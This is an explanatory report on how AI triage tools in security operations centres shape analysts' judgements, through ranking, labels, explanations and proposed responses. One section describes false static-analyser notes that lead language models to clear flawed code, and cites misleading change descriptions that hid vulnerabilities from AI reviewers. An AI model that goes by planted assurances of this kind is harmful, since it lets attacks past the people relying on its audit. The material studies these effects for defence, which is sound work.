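The ranking is sensitive to its technical settings. On a separate set of 261 queues, raising *k*₁ from 1.5 to 2 increased the match from 78.4% to 91.3%. The jump is surprisingly large, given that the change only raises the count of a component seen twice from 1.43 to 1.5. The best value was also the highest one tried, so a higher one might do better. Freitas and colleagues fixed the setting before the main test, so they did not fit it to the 1,000 queues. They warn that other security products may need different values.

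Outsiders can reproduce only part of the work because the researchers' weights remain secret. Freitas and colleagues released expert rankings for 499 older queues, on which the formula matched the experts at 98.9% without any of those weights. They attribute the higher figure partly to the age of the data, which predates many of the customer-written and third-party rules that now make queues noisy.

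The test measured whether the incidents that experts thought belonged near the top of the queue were ranked there. It did not measure what analysts did next, so it also doesn't show whether the ranking helped stop attacks.

### What analysts did with the new order

Freitas and colleagues also found that users kept the default order in 97.4% of 354,403 sessions at 4,266 organisations and re-sorted the queue in the rest, about 9,200 sessions.

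That figure is weak evidence that the order is good. People often leave a default alone whatever its merits, and an analyst who disagrees with the ranking can scroll down and open the fourteenth incident without re-sorting anything. An analyst who never scrolls down doesn't see the lower-ranked incidents, and so can't judge whether any of them belong higher. It would help to know how many users had kept the old newest-first order. If that was also about 97%, the new figure would show only that users rarely change the sort order. Freitas and colleagues treat it as a sign that customers have adopted the interface, not as proof that the ranking makes analysts more productive.

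They also looked at which incidents analysts opened. For each organisation and day, they took the incidents with a score of at least 80 or a "high" severity label and made two top-ten lists, one ranked by the tool's score and one by severity. The lists agreed on 79.6% of places. Where they differed, analysts opened the details of the tool's picks 56.3% more often than those of the severity picks. Over the whole top ten, they opened the tool's picks 5.8% more often.

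Position in the queue could account for the whole 56.3%, even if analysts had no preference for the tool's choices. The queue was in the tool's order by default, so the tool's picks were in the first ten places and the severity picks it had left out of them were further down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts open 25% of the alerts in the first ten places and 16% of those just below, regardless of content. The tool's picks would then get 25/16, or about 1.56, times as many openings as the severity picks.

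Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that "engagement reflects both incident selection and display position", and decline to treat the figure as a causal estimate. Some of the difference probably comes from merit, given how much better the ranking matched the experts, but the data aren't enough to tell how much. Showing some analysts the same incidents in random order would separate the effect of merit from that of display position.

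Colour, as well as position, draws analysts to the top of the queue. UC Today's *Microsoft Defender Rolls Out AI-Powered Incident Prioritizer to Tackle SOC Alert Fatigue* reports that the queue colours incidents red above a score of 85, orange from 15 to 85 and grey below 15. The older queue showed 30 days of incidents by default, but Microsoft says the new one shows the last week. A grey incident that nobody opens in its first week may therefore drop out of the default view.

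### How a cue draws attention from everything else

A high position, a red label and a score of 95 all work as cues, meaning signals that tell people where to look. Cues exist because searching is slow. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, a doctoral dissertation on displays that people wear on their heads, uses a standard model in which the time to find a target among *N* items is

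*a* + *tN*/2

where *t* is the time to inspect one item and *a* is the time to respond once the target is found. People inspect items one by one and on average get through half of them first. A perfect cue reduces the time to *a* + *t*.

The 9.5% match for a random order in Microsoft's test implies a typical queue of about 105 incidents. At ten minutes each, an analyst who opened them at random would take 525 minutes on average, longer than a shift, to reach the most important one. With a perfect cue, it would take ten minutes.

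A cue may also make people notice less of what it doesn't point to. The evidence for this comes from other fields, mainly military search and surgery.

*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes an experiment with 16 people, half of them military personnel. The participants sat in a room with hilly terrain projected on the walls and searched the terrain for tanks, soldiers and land mines. A simulated helmet display showed an arrow pointing towards every tank but never towards a soldier. On one trial in ten, the scene also contained a nuclear device, close to either a tank or a soldier. No arrow pointed to the device, but the researchers had given it more contrast than the other targets so that it would stand out, and had told participants that reporting it took priority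 over everything else.

Participants found the device 72% of the time when it was near an uncued soldier, but 53% of the time when it was near a cued tank, even though it was easy to see and they all knew it was the most important target.

Some of that drop may have come from participants stopping their search early. They reported one object per trial, and the arrow led them to the tank quickly, so they had less time to come across the device. But a SOC analyst can stop early too, by working through the red incidents until the shift ends. Tanks and soldiers also look different, so one may have been more distracting than the other.

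A small surgical study described in the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* points the same way. People with computer-generated image guidance worked faster and more precisely than those without it. But only 14 of the 40 people given one of four kinds of guidance noticed an unexpected surgical clip in view, compared with 9 of the 10 without guidance. The original paper didn't explain how noticing the clip was measured, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

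Later experiments gave less consistent results. For *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, a thesis at Flinders University in Australia, Nicoll (2024) tracked people's eyes as they played a video game in which they watched for armed threats. In the first experiment, each player met a rare, uncued threat repeatedly, and cues to the common threats did not reliably make players miss it more often. In the second, each player met the rare threat only once, and those with cues missed it more often, even when the cues were uninformative. When Nicoll repeated the second experiment in virtual reality, uninformative cues had little effect, but informative cues had much the same effect as before.

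In Warden's three experiments, people showed only a trend towards missing the uncued, high-priority target. Cues made searching more efficient in all three, but people also followed cues that pointed to the wrong object.

The benefit of a cue is well established, but the harm is less certain. Nicoll's results suggest that the harm may be largest for something people meet only once. That would be a problem for SOCs, because a serious and unfamiliar attack is such an event. In Microsoft's queue, the counterpart of the nuclear device would be an urgent incident whose components are common, have low weights, or are too new to count. None of these experiments used security analysts, whose situation differs in ways that could make the harm smaller or larger. An analyst can come back to the queue the next day, which the people in the projected terrain could not do. But the nuclear device was in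 the scene in front of those people, while an incident in position 80 isn't on the analyst's screen.

### When a shortlist helps

An analyst who looks only at the top of a queue is in effect choosing from a shortlist. In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) worked out mathematically when this arrangement beats leaving the choice to the person or the algorithm alone. In their model, an algorithm ranks *n* items and shows the top *k* to a person, who picks one. They succeed if that item is the best of the *n*. Both can misorder the items, and an ordering is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order.

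In an example with three incidents, one urgent, one middling and one routine, each pair the tool puts in the wrong order halves the probability of that ordering. The tool then ranks the urgent incident first 4/7 of the time (57.1%), second 2/7 and last 1/7. If the analyst is equally accurate, either one working alone would pick the urgent incident 57.1% of the time.

Now the tool shows the analyst its top two. In 4/7 of cases these are the urgent and the middling incident, and the analyst, judging independently, picks correctly 2/3 of the time. In 2/7 of cases they are the urgent and the routine one, which are easier to tell apart, and the analyst is right 16/21 of the time. In the remaining 1/7, the urgent incident isn't on the list. The chance of success is

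(4/7 × 2/3) + (2/7 × 16/21) = 59.9%

The analyst and the tool together do better than either alone, even though the shortlist omits the urgent incident one time in seven. The tool removes some of the incidents that would have misled the analyst, and the analyst corrects some of the tool's mistakes.

This works only if the analyst judges independently. Suppose instead that the analyst takes the tool's order as the truth, while still making slips at the same rate. The analyst then picks the tool's first choice 2/3 of the time and its second choice 1/3 of the time, whichever of them is urgent:

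(4/7 × 2/3) + (2/7 × 1/3) = 47.6%

That is worse than the tool alone, because this analyst adds errors but no knowledge of the incidents. An analyst who always took the top item without making mistakes would match the tool's 57.1%.

Donahue and colleagues proved both results more generally. A shortlist of two always helps when the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and independent. If the person is fully anchored, meaning that they treat the algorithm's order as correct, the pair always does worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate either of them is. In simulations with five items and partial anchoring, the pair still did better if the anchoring was weak or the list was short. With strong anchoring, the best length can be one, which leaves the choice to the algorithm.

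In a plain-language summary of *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue (2023) explains that the person's accuracy matters more than the algorithm's because the person makes the final choice. She adds that where algorithms already outperform people, a gain from combining the two will be extremely hard to get.

The model is simpler than a SOC, where analysts handle many incidents in a shift and aren't looking for a single best one. It also assumes that the person and the algorithm use the same standard for "best". Still, it explains how analysts can have a useful role when a tool ranks their incidents. They need knowledge that the tool lacks, as the university analysts had when they knew which odd network tunnels were ordinary on their campus, and they need to apply it before they settle on the tool's order.

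Showing the queue's top ten incidents in random order, without scores or colours, might help with the second part. Freitas and colleagues say that having the right incidents in the visible set matters more than their exact order, and their main measure reflects this, so the match with the experts would still be 92.8%. Analysts would no longer see which of the ten the tool ranks as most urgent. That would be a real loss for a SOC that can investigate only three a day, but a SOC that gets through all ten would be affected much less, mainly by delays in reaching urgent incidents.

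Anchoring does further harm when many people share one ranking, because they start to make the same mistakes. In *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation*, Karge, Ferguson and colleagues modelled a group that votes on the right answer after seeing an AI system's top choice. In one of their examples, 50 people choose among three answers, and each person is on average at least 30 percentage points more likely to pick the right answer than either wrong one. The AI is right only 20% of the time, and each person has a 10% chance of copying it. The model's lower bound on how often the group is right falls from 79% without the AI to 16% with it.

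These are worst-case guarantees, and the group would usually do much better than 16%. Karge and colleagues also note that their bound falls with more copying even when the AI is always right, so it isn't evidence that following a good ranking does harm. It supports the more modest conclusion that a second analyst is a weaker check on the first if both began with the same top ten.

### Whose priorities the order follows

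A SOC that rejects Microsoft's ranking has to order its queue some other way, and sorting by severity or time did far worse. This is a strong argument for using a better method than those two, but a weaker one for Microsoft's particular weights.

Replacing severity order with the standard BM25 formula, which anyone can read and check, raised the match with the experts by 26.5 percentage points. The researchers' weights and the limit on labels added another 14.2 points, nearly all of it from the weights. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from BM25 and one third from judgements that customers can't inspect. Freitas and colleagues say they withhold the weights because these contain proprietary research. Publishing them in full would also carry a risk, because attackers have a reason to influence rankings.

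The test doesn't establish that those judgements are right, because it compared one group of security researchers, who set the weights, with expert security researchers who reviewed the queues. Hiding the scores stopped the reviewers from favouring the tool's choices, but it couldn't remove a view of priority that both groups already shared. If people with similar training agree that an odd command on a domain controller matters more than a payroll clerk's forwarded mail, the tool will match the experts, and both may be wrong for a company that runs other firms' payrolls. The reviewers' criteria included "potential business impact", which a customer's own staff are usually better placed to judge.

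Many of the weights are probably uncontroversial. If a rule floods the queue with test alerts, nearly everyone will want those alerts ranked lower. The formula also did well on the older data, where it needed no weights, which suggests that much of their value lies in suppressing noise. But the researchers single out rules written by customers and other vendors as a source of that noise. A customer may have written such a rule because it covers something Microsoft's products don't. Microsoft also competes with some of the vendors whose alerts it ranks. Nothing in the results suggests that it favours its own products, but customers have no way to check.

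The evidence from customers is thin. All seventeen who answered a survey said that the factors shown beside each score helped them understand it, but only ten said the scores reflected incident priority, while six said they partly did and one said they didn't. The respondents had chosen to take part, and Freitas and colleagues don't treat the survey as unbiased.

Microsoft has built a way for customers to act on that disagreement. Each customer gets its own weight for each component, between 0.5 and 2, which is multiplied by the weight Microsoft's researchers set. An analyst could vote to show a component more or less often, and six votes in a row in the same direction would move the customer's weight from 1 to its limit. In the payroll example, three votes for mail forwarding would raise its weight to 1.41 and put the payroll incident first, with 16.7 points against 16.1. Freitas and colleagues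 tested this feature, but it isn't switched on in the product. For now, customers who disagree with the order can re-sort the queue or scroll past the top, but they can't correct the score.

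## Labelling and explaining each alert

When an analyst opens the payroll clerk's incident, they usually see the tool's severity label, verdict and summary first. The logs are several clicks away, and the analyst may not read them. If they do, they read them with the tool's description in mind.

In many products, the severity label is set in the detection rule. The rule's author therefore chose "medium" before the clerk signed in, without knowing that this account can change where salaries are sent. Ndichu and colleagues report that, according to surveys of SOC research, severity alone is inadequate for setting priorities.

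A summary leaves more room to choose which facts to include. A model could accurately write that the clerk signed in with the right password and that the tool found no malware, or that someone signed in from a new country at 03:12 and began forwarding the clerk's mail twenty minutes later. An analyst with ten minutes to spend might well close the case after reading the first version and escalate it after reading the second. Most of the practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* valued language models for repetitive work such as reports and summaries of threat intelligence, while a majority rejected them for incident analysis. That distinction is hard to maintain when a model summarises an incident, because the model has already chosen the facts that the analyst will analyse.

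### The same facts in different words

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease likely to kill 600 people. In one version of the question, programme A saves 200 people, while B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other version describes the same programmes by how many people die. 400 people die under A, while B has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do.

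*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, includes a repeat of the test on a scale from 1 (strongly for A, the safe option) to 6 (strongly for B, the gamble). The average answer was 2.85 when the question counted lives saved and 3.84 when it counted deaths, so the wording moved the average answer across the midpoint towards the gamble. A later round gave almost the same result. This is a pure case of steering as defined here, because only the wording changed. A SOC could face the same choice about 600 laptops and a spreading infection.

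The test with participants most like security staff used professional software engineers. In *The Risk-Taking Software Engineer* (2023), Graf-Vlachy gave them a work scenario with a cautious option and a risky one, and worded the options as either gains or losses. The engineers took more risks when the options were worded as losses, according to the summary in *Sometimes You Just Gotta Risk It for the Biscuit* (2024). Graf-Vlachy found no link between risk-taking and personality traits. Framing effects also tend to persist when people think a choice through fully, so giving analysts more time per alert might not remove them.

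There is little evidence from security analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) examined how signals of a tool's reliability affect the choice between escalating and closing an alert. Unlike Microsoft's trial, which used real analysts, it used simulated ones, so it can't show how real analysts read a label.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono tested an AI agent that examines the suspicious emails employees report, judges each one malicious or harmless, and writes a short explanation. After dropping 13 people who scored well below guessing, the trial had 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft. Each worked through 25 real emails in one of three groups, assigned at random:

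- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "Aware" group (56) saw the emails that the agent judged malicious first, and had its verdict and explanation for every email.
- The "Blind" group (59) saw the emails in the agent's order, but without verdicts, explanations or any mention of AI.

The agent classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, including the 11 malicious ones, so Bono planted errors to find out what analysts do when it is wrong. Every queue contained one harmless email labelled malicious and one malicious email labelled harmless, each with a plausible explanation for the false verdict. The Aware and Blind groups therefore got five emails labelled malicious first, four of them real attacks, and then twenty labelled harmless, one of which was an attack. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious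 verdicts and about 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct, which matches those proportions.

Analysts using the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. This figure assumes that the agent closes every email it judges harmless, as the product does, so it includes only the analysts' work on emails the agent labelled malicious. Bono applied the same rule to the Blind group and attributed 83% of the gain to closing the emails judged harmless and 17% to seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations.

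The 83% figure isn't surprising, because only 12% of the collection was malicious. An analyst who read only the malicious emails would read about one email in eight and find roughly eight times as many attacks per minute, even if the emails had no labels. The measured gain was smaller, partly because the Aware group spent 53% more time on each malicious email.

The gain of 6.5 also applies only if the agent never errs. In Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples, about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts were correct, and it caught about 80% of attacks. At that accuracy the gain is 5.0, which is still large, but the agent closes 20 of every 100 malicious emails without an analyst reading them. Analysts recognise 88% of the other 80, so the SOC finds about 70 of the 100. Control analysts, who read everything, found 79%. The difference could be due to chance, and few SOCs can read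 everything, but the possible drop in detection is worth watching.

### Agreement with right and wrong verdicts

Bono also had the Aware group review the emails that the product would have closed. The table gives the share of analysts' decisions that matched the agent's verdict. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its column shows how often analysts would have agreed anyway.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group |
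|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious (right) | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Harmless (right) | 86% | 65% |
| Attack | Harmless (planted error) | 46% | 17% |

Bono concludes from the first two rows that analysts did not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts. The differences in those rows are small enough to be due to chance. But each analyst saw only one harmless email with a malicious verdict, so the data are also compatible with a 20-point rise in false agreement.

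Labelling an alert harmless had a clear effect on the analysts' decisions. Of the 56 Aware analysts, 26 cleared the attack that the agent had labelled harmless, compared with 9 of the 52 control analysts. Agreement with harmless verdicts was 21 percentage points higher in the Aware group when the verdict was right and 29 points higher when it was wrong, so the extra trust did not go mainly to correct verdicts.

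The analysts may not have been careless. They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. If *p* is the chance that an email is malicious, calling it malicious earns 4*p* points on average and calling it harmless earns 1 − *p*, so an analyst should call it malicious when *p* is above 20%. If an email is labelled harmless and such labels are right 95% of the time, *p* is 5%. The analyst should then call it harmless too, unless its contents are about five times as typical of attacks as of harmless mail.

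The table's rates also give a rough count for a whole queue. Both groups found about 4.1 of the five attacks. The control group wrongly flagged about seven of the twenty harmless emails, and the Aware group about three. That works out at 29 points out of 40 without the agent and 33 with it. An analyst who copied all the agent's verdicts without opening an email would have scored 35.

When analysts read the whole queue, the agent's verdicts more than halved the false alarms and left the number of attacks found about the same. But with the verdicts, analysts missed more of the attacks that the agent had also missed, which are the ones a SOC most needs a person to catch.

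The comparison between 46% and 17% mixes the effect of the label with the effect of queue position. In the Aware group, the mislabelled attack always came after the first five emails, among 19 harmless ones. In the control group it could come anywhere. Someone who has just read ten harmless emails in a row may expect the eleventh to be harmless whatever its label. The Blind group had the same order without the labels, so its miss rate on these emails would separate the two effects, but Bono doesn't report it. The closer that rate was to 46% rather than 17%, the more the order, rather than the label, would explain the extra misses.

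Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent and supplied the emails and the accuracy estimates. The errors were also planted, and real ones may come with more or less convincing explanations. Still, the paper reports the unflattering 46% alongside its better results, and uses it to argue that a SOC loses little by letting the agent close such emails without a person reading them.

### How far a truthful label can steer

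The Aware analysts knew how reliable the verdicts were, but that knowledge protects them less than one might hope. *Bayesian Persuasion*, by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow (2011), describes a prosecutor who never lies and a judge who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the prosecutor gathers evidence. The prosecutor still gets twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants by choosing how finely the evidence separates the guilty from the innocent. The paper's numbers also apply to alerts.

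Suppose 30 of 100 alerts come from attacks, and a tool can correctly identify all 30. The analyst acts on any alert with at least a 50% chance of being an attack. Without labels, each alert has a 30% chance, so the analyst acts on none. If the tool labels the attacks, the analyst acts on those 30.

Suppose the tool marks all 30 attacks and 30 of the harmless alerts "suspicious", and the remaining 40 "clear". An analyst who knows this rule works out that a suspicious alert has a 50% chance of being an attack, and acts on all 60. Every label is true and the analyst makes no error, yet half the responses go to harmless alerts.

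No labelling scheme can get this analyst to act on more than 60. Let *b* be the base rate, *t* the chance at which the analyst acts, and *s* the share of alerts acted on. At least *ts* of all alerts must then be attacks that the analyst acts on, and there are only *b* attacks to go round:

*ts* ≤ *b*, so *s* ≤ *b*/*t* = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6

A lower threshold lets the label include more harmless alerts. At the 4% cut-off in the earlier staffing example, it can include 24 for each real attack.

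A provider can also use this method to make analysts act on fewer alerts. If 60 of 100 alerts were attacks, an analyst without labels would act on all of them. If the provider labels 39 of the attacks and all 40 harmless alerts "low confidence", the chance that an alert in that group is an attack falls to 49%, and the analyst ignores all 79, including the 39 attacks.

This can happen without the vendor planning it. A vendor that customers blame for missed attacks, but rarely for false alarms, has reason enough to let the "suspicious" label cover more alerts. Finer labels would fix the problem, since the tool in the example had already identified the attacks before grouping them with other alerts. Anyone judging a real tool can ask what share of the alerts under each label turn out to be attacks, and whether the tool has a score that could split the group. The orange band in Microsoft's incident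 queue is an example of a broad label, though the queue also shows the score.

### When explanations help

Explanations can help an analyst find flaws in a tool's reasoning, but they can also lead the analyst to rely on it too much. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reviews research in which explanations increased people's over-reliance on AI, and other research in which they reduced it. Explanations helped when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone.

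For the payroll login, the explanation "activity is consistent with the user's travel pattern" sounds reasoned, but an analyst who doubts it has to redo the investigation. "Travel request approved on Monday, valid in this country until Friday", with a link to the request, takes a few seconds to check. The analyst can also see the mistake if the link opens someone else's request.

Even when an AI gives no explanations, the effort involved affects whether people correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

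An explanation can also play down evidence against its verdict. Bono prints two examples of the phishing agent's output. In the one for a malicious email, the agent described the business context as apparently legitimate but treated this as a likely trick to gain credibility. In the one for a harmless email, it noted that the sender was new and the domain's reputation unknown, but discounted both facts because the rest looked normal. Both judgements may be right, but because each explanation dismisses the contrary evidence, a reader in a hurry can't tell how close the decision was.

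One response is to restrict what a reassuring verdict can be based on, as Tsegai and colleagues did with AIDA's rule for closing alerts. They also tell the agent that makes the final decision that the contents of some alerts may be the only trace that exists. The agent may assign a confidence of 0.8 or more only to verdicts that the evidence directly supports.

Another method, which Liu and Gao list among those that reduce over-reliance, is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *ContextBuddy* (2025) warns that delaying recommendations can make experienced analysts rely too little on a good tool. Its tool instead shows the evidence for and against each type of intrusion without recommending one. The analyst makes the judgment, but the tool still selects the evidence they see.

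Having analysts decide before they see the label also leaves a record of their initial judgement. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a controlled comparison of four explanation styles, used such a record to count "decision reversals", cases in which a participant changed an initial judgement after reading the explanation. The count is most useful when the right answers are also known, as they were in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study from medicine. In 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI support, experts switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold only 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure did not make the bad switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

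Training may help, although the analysts in Bono's trial were professionals. In a military study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The difference could be due to the academy's selection of students, its teaching, or both.

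### When the reader is another model

In newer triage systems, a language model is often the first to read a label. Liu and Gao tested how models treat such input, using code instead of alerts. They took pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired, and asked models to judge each as vulnerable or safe. They attached notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it.

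Some of the notes were false. A false assurance was a note that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm was a note that an existing check was missing. A model could refute either by reading the code. The study covered 916 pairs, eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits.

The model deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the flawed functions with true notes, but only 64% with false assurances about the same operations. False alarms made it more accurate on the repaired functions. It correctly cleared 79% of them, up from 67% with true notes, because it looked for the check and found it. Liu and Gao then fixed their hypothesis in advance and tested seven new models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

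To compare the two, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

asymmetry = [Pr(safe | false assurance) − Pr(safe | true notes)] − [Pr(vulnerable | false alarm) − Pr(vulnerable | true notes)]

The result would be zero if a model followed both kinds equally. Across the seven new models, the result averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24).

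The models could usually have spotted the false assurances. In its audits, deepseek-chat disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao had it check each claim as a separate task, it refuted 79% of the claims in the false alarms and 76% of those in the false assurances. During the audits, it had more reason to examine the code after an alarm than after an assurance. Part of the gap may also arise because it is harder to establish that a check is absent than to find one that exists.

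Bono's analysts were similarly swayed by "harmless" verdicts but barely by "malicious" ones. The resemblance is only suggestive because of the problem with queue position. It does fit *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, in which SOC practitioners' concern shifted from false alarms to missed attacks as they delegated more to language models.

Telling a model to be careful did little good. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions, but by only 8 on a new set, where the gain could be due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note didn't help either. Instructions may not work any better on people. In the study by Banstola and colleagues, the university's analysts were told to treat the Companion's output as decision support and not as authoritative. They still reused its text in nine out of ten reports,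 though much of that text may have been good enough to reuse.

Liu and Gao had more success when they used a separate request to check every claim against the code, then showed the auditing model which claims the code contradicted. In development, this worked better than hiding those claims. In a test on new functions, deepseek-chat's accuracy rose from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, and did not fall when the notes were true. A second model gained 6 points, which could be due to chance.

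All eleven configurations came from Chinese vendors, most ran with reasoning switched off, and none used the strongest models of 2026. Auditing a single function is also simpler than investigating an alert. But triage agents receive similar input all day, such as "known device" or "sender verified", and some of it comes from people with a motive to make things look safe. Liu and Gao cite work by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which misleading descriptions attached to code changes hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI review systems in production use.

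### Correct warnings at 3CX

In March 2023, attackers got malicious code into the desktop app of 3CX, a phone software company with more than 600,000 business customers. *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, a warning from the Irish government's NCSC, notes that the altered app was digitally signed. This made it look like a genuine update.

The security company SentinelOne saw a spike in detections of 3CX's desktop app from 22 March, and its product automatically blocked the app for about a week, according to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*. When customers raised this on 3CX's forum, the moderators appeared to blame an error by SentinelOne and advised them to contact SentinelOne. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute wrote soon afterwards that 3CX had at first dismissed the warnings as a false alarm. 3CX's *security incident update* begins on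 29 March, when the company received reports of the attack from a third party. TechTarget could not establish whether 3CX's security team had looked into the customers' complaints before then.

For a single alert, the moderators' guess was reasonable. Take the earlier example of a detector that is right 99% of the time and a base rate of 1 in 10,000. One alarm leaves only a 1% chance of an attack. But several security products were flagging the app. If a second detector of the same quality raises an alarm independently, the odds become

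(1/9,999) × 99 × 99 ≈ 0.98

which is a chance of almost 50%. Real products are not fully independent, since a harmless oddity in a new version can set off several at once, so the true figure would have been lower. It would still have justified a look. The forum was the one place where these separate warnings came together, and the "SentinelOne error" label sent each customer off to settle the matter alone.

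The warnings were also hard to check. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) is a marketing piece, but the company's product also blocked the app, and the piece includes details a vendor might have preferred to omit. One customer complained that the block had "demolished my call center", and others overrode it. Palo Alto's own researchers needed almost a day to work out what their software had detected. A customer with a one-line alert and no working phones had little chance of doing the same, and the app's maker was offering reassurance.

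After the attack, 3CX promised a formal plan for handling alerts. Its forum now has a section called *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where staff monitor the warnings that customers post, escalate them to "the company creating the alert" and report back, so customers no longer have to contact the security vendor themselves. But the section's description doesn't mention any check of 3CX's own software.

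## Offering responses and setting the default

When a triage tool proposes a response, such as disabling the payroll clerk's account, the way it presents the proposal affects how much work the analyst must do to choose a different response, and what happens if the analyst does nothing.

### From open lists to vetoes

| Form | The payroll login | If the analyst does nothing | To do something else |
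|---|---|---|---|
| Open list | A dozen possible actions and a blank box | Nothing happens | Pick another action or type one |
| Short list | "Reset the password" or "Disable the account" | Nothing happens | Leave the list and find the action elsewhere |
| Single recommendation | "Disable the account" | Nothing happens | Reject the advice and work out an alternative |
| Pre-selected action | "Disable the account", already ticked | Nothing happens until someone presses "Confirm" | Untick the box and choose again, perhaps with a written reason |
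| Action with a veto | "This account will be disabled in ten minutes" | The tool disables the account | Notice in time and cancel |

One way to tell advice from action is to consider what happens if no analyst responds. The account stays open if the tool only offers a list of responses, a recommendation or a ticked box, but the tool disables the account if it is set to act unless an analyst vetoes the action. Whatever the legal test of who decided, a tool with the veto setting does more than advise, because it selects the response and carries it out, and the analyst can only interrupt.

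A veto is useful only if someone sees the incident in time to use it. In the NCSA database break-in, a ten-minute veto window would have closed more than three hours before an analyst recognised the attack. An automatic block would have been welcome, but it would have taken effect without an analyst's review, so it would not have been advice.

Unused vetoes also make the record misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts open 40% of such incidents before time runs out, and that they would cancel a quarter of any actions they looked at. They cancel 10% of all actions and miss another 15% that they would have cancelled. A manager who sees only the 10% may conclude that analysts agreed with the other 90%.

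A pre-ticked box still leaves the action to the analyst, but people often keep the default. Users left Microsoft's default queue order unchanged in 97.4% of sessions. If accepting takes one click and rejecting requires a typed reason, a busy analyst has a further incentive to accept.

### What the power to propose is worth

In 1978 the political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled what someone gains by being the only one who can make a proposal. In their model, an agency proposes a budget and voters can only accept or refuse it. If they refuse, the budget goes back to a level fixed in advance.

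The same model works for containment, the steps a SOC takes to stop an attack from spreading. Put the possible responses to the payroll login on a scale from 0 to 10:

- 0: leave everything running
- 3: end the session
- 4: end the session and reset the password
- 5: do that and also block sign-ins from abroad
- 7: disable the account
- 10: disconnect the whole payroll department

The analyst wants 4. The tool's scoring favours 7, perhaps because its designers worried most about missed attacks. If refusing leads to a response *q*, the analyst accepts a proposal *x* when it is at least as close to 4 as *q* is:

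|*x* − 4| ≤ |*q* − 4|

Suppose refusing the proposal means 0, so the attacker keeps full access. The analyst's ideal is 4, which is 4 points from 0 but only 3 from the proposed 7, so the analyst accepts 7 and would even have accepted 8. If refusing means 3 instead, the analyst can refuse and be only 1 point from the ideal, and so accepts nothing above 5. An analyst who can amend the proposal changes the 7 to a 4.

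The table shows the response closest to 7 that the tool can get when the analyst can only accept or refuse.

| Refusing means | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

The analyst has the same opinion of the login in every column, yet the result ranges from 4 to 7. A bad default gives more power to whoever proposes the response, because the analyst has to compare the proposal with the default instead of with the best response. The default can be too drastic or too weak. A tool can get a 7 approved as easily when the default is to disconnect the whole department as when it is to leave the attacker inside.

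The agency in Romer and Rosenthal's model knows what voters will accept, but a triage tool may lack that information about analysts. If the tool always proposes 7 and refusing means 3, the analyst refuses and the result is 3, which is less than the analyst wanted. To get 5, the tool has to adjust its proposals to what analysts accept. A vendor that trained a tool on acceptance rates could produce that adjustment without intending it.

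The right to amend also loses value if amending takes effort. If the analyst dislikes rewriting the response as much as a result 1 point from their ideal, they will accept a proposal of 5. If they dislike it as much as a result 3 points away, they will accept 7, as they did when refusing meant 0. A SOC can therefore weaken the tool's proposal power by making amendments quick or by making refusal safe, for example by having a refusal end the session while someone investigates further.

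The model assumes that the analyst already knows which response they prefer. In practice, a recommendation to disable the account may also give the analyst information about how dangerous the login is. To separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the information, researchers need a case where people received advice without any new information, and Kentucky's courts came close to providing one.

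### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

When police in Kentucky arrest someone, a court officer phones a judge, describes the case, and gets a decision on bail within a few minutes. In 2011 the officers used a checklist that gave each defendant 0 to 24 points for the risk of missing court or being rearrested. They told judges only whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14 or more). In June that year, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk".

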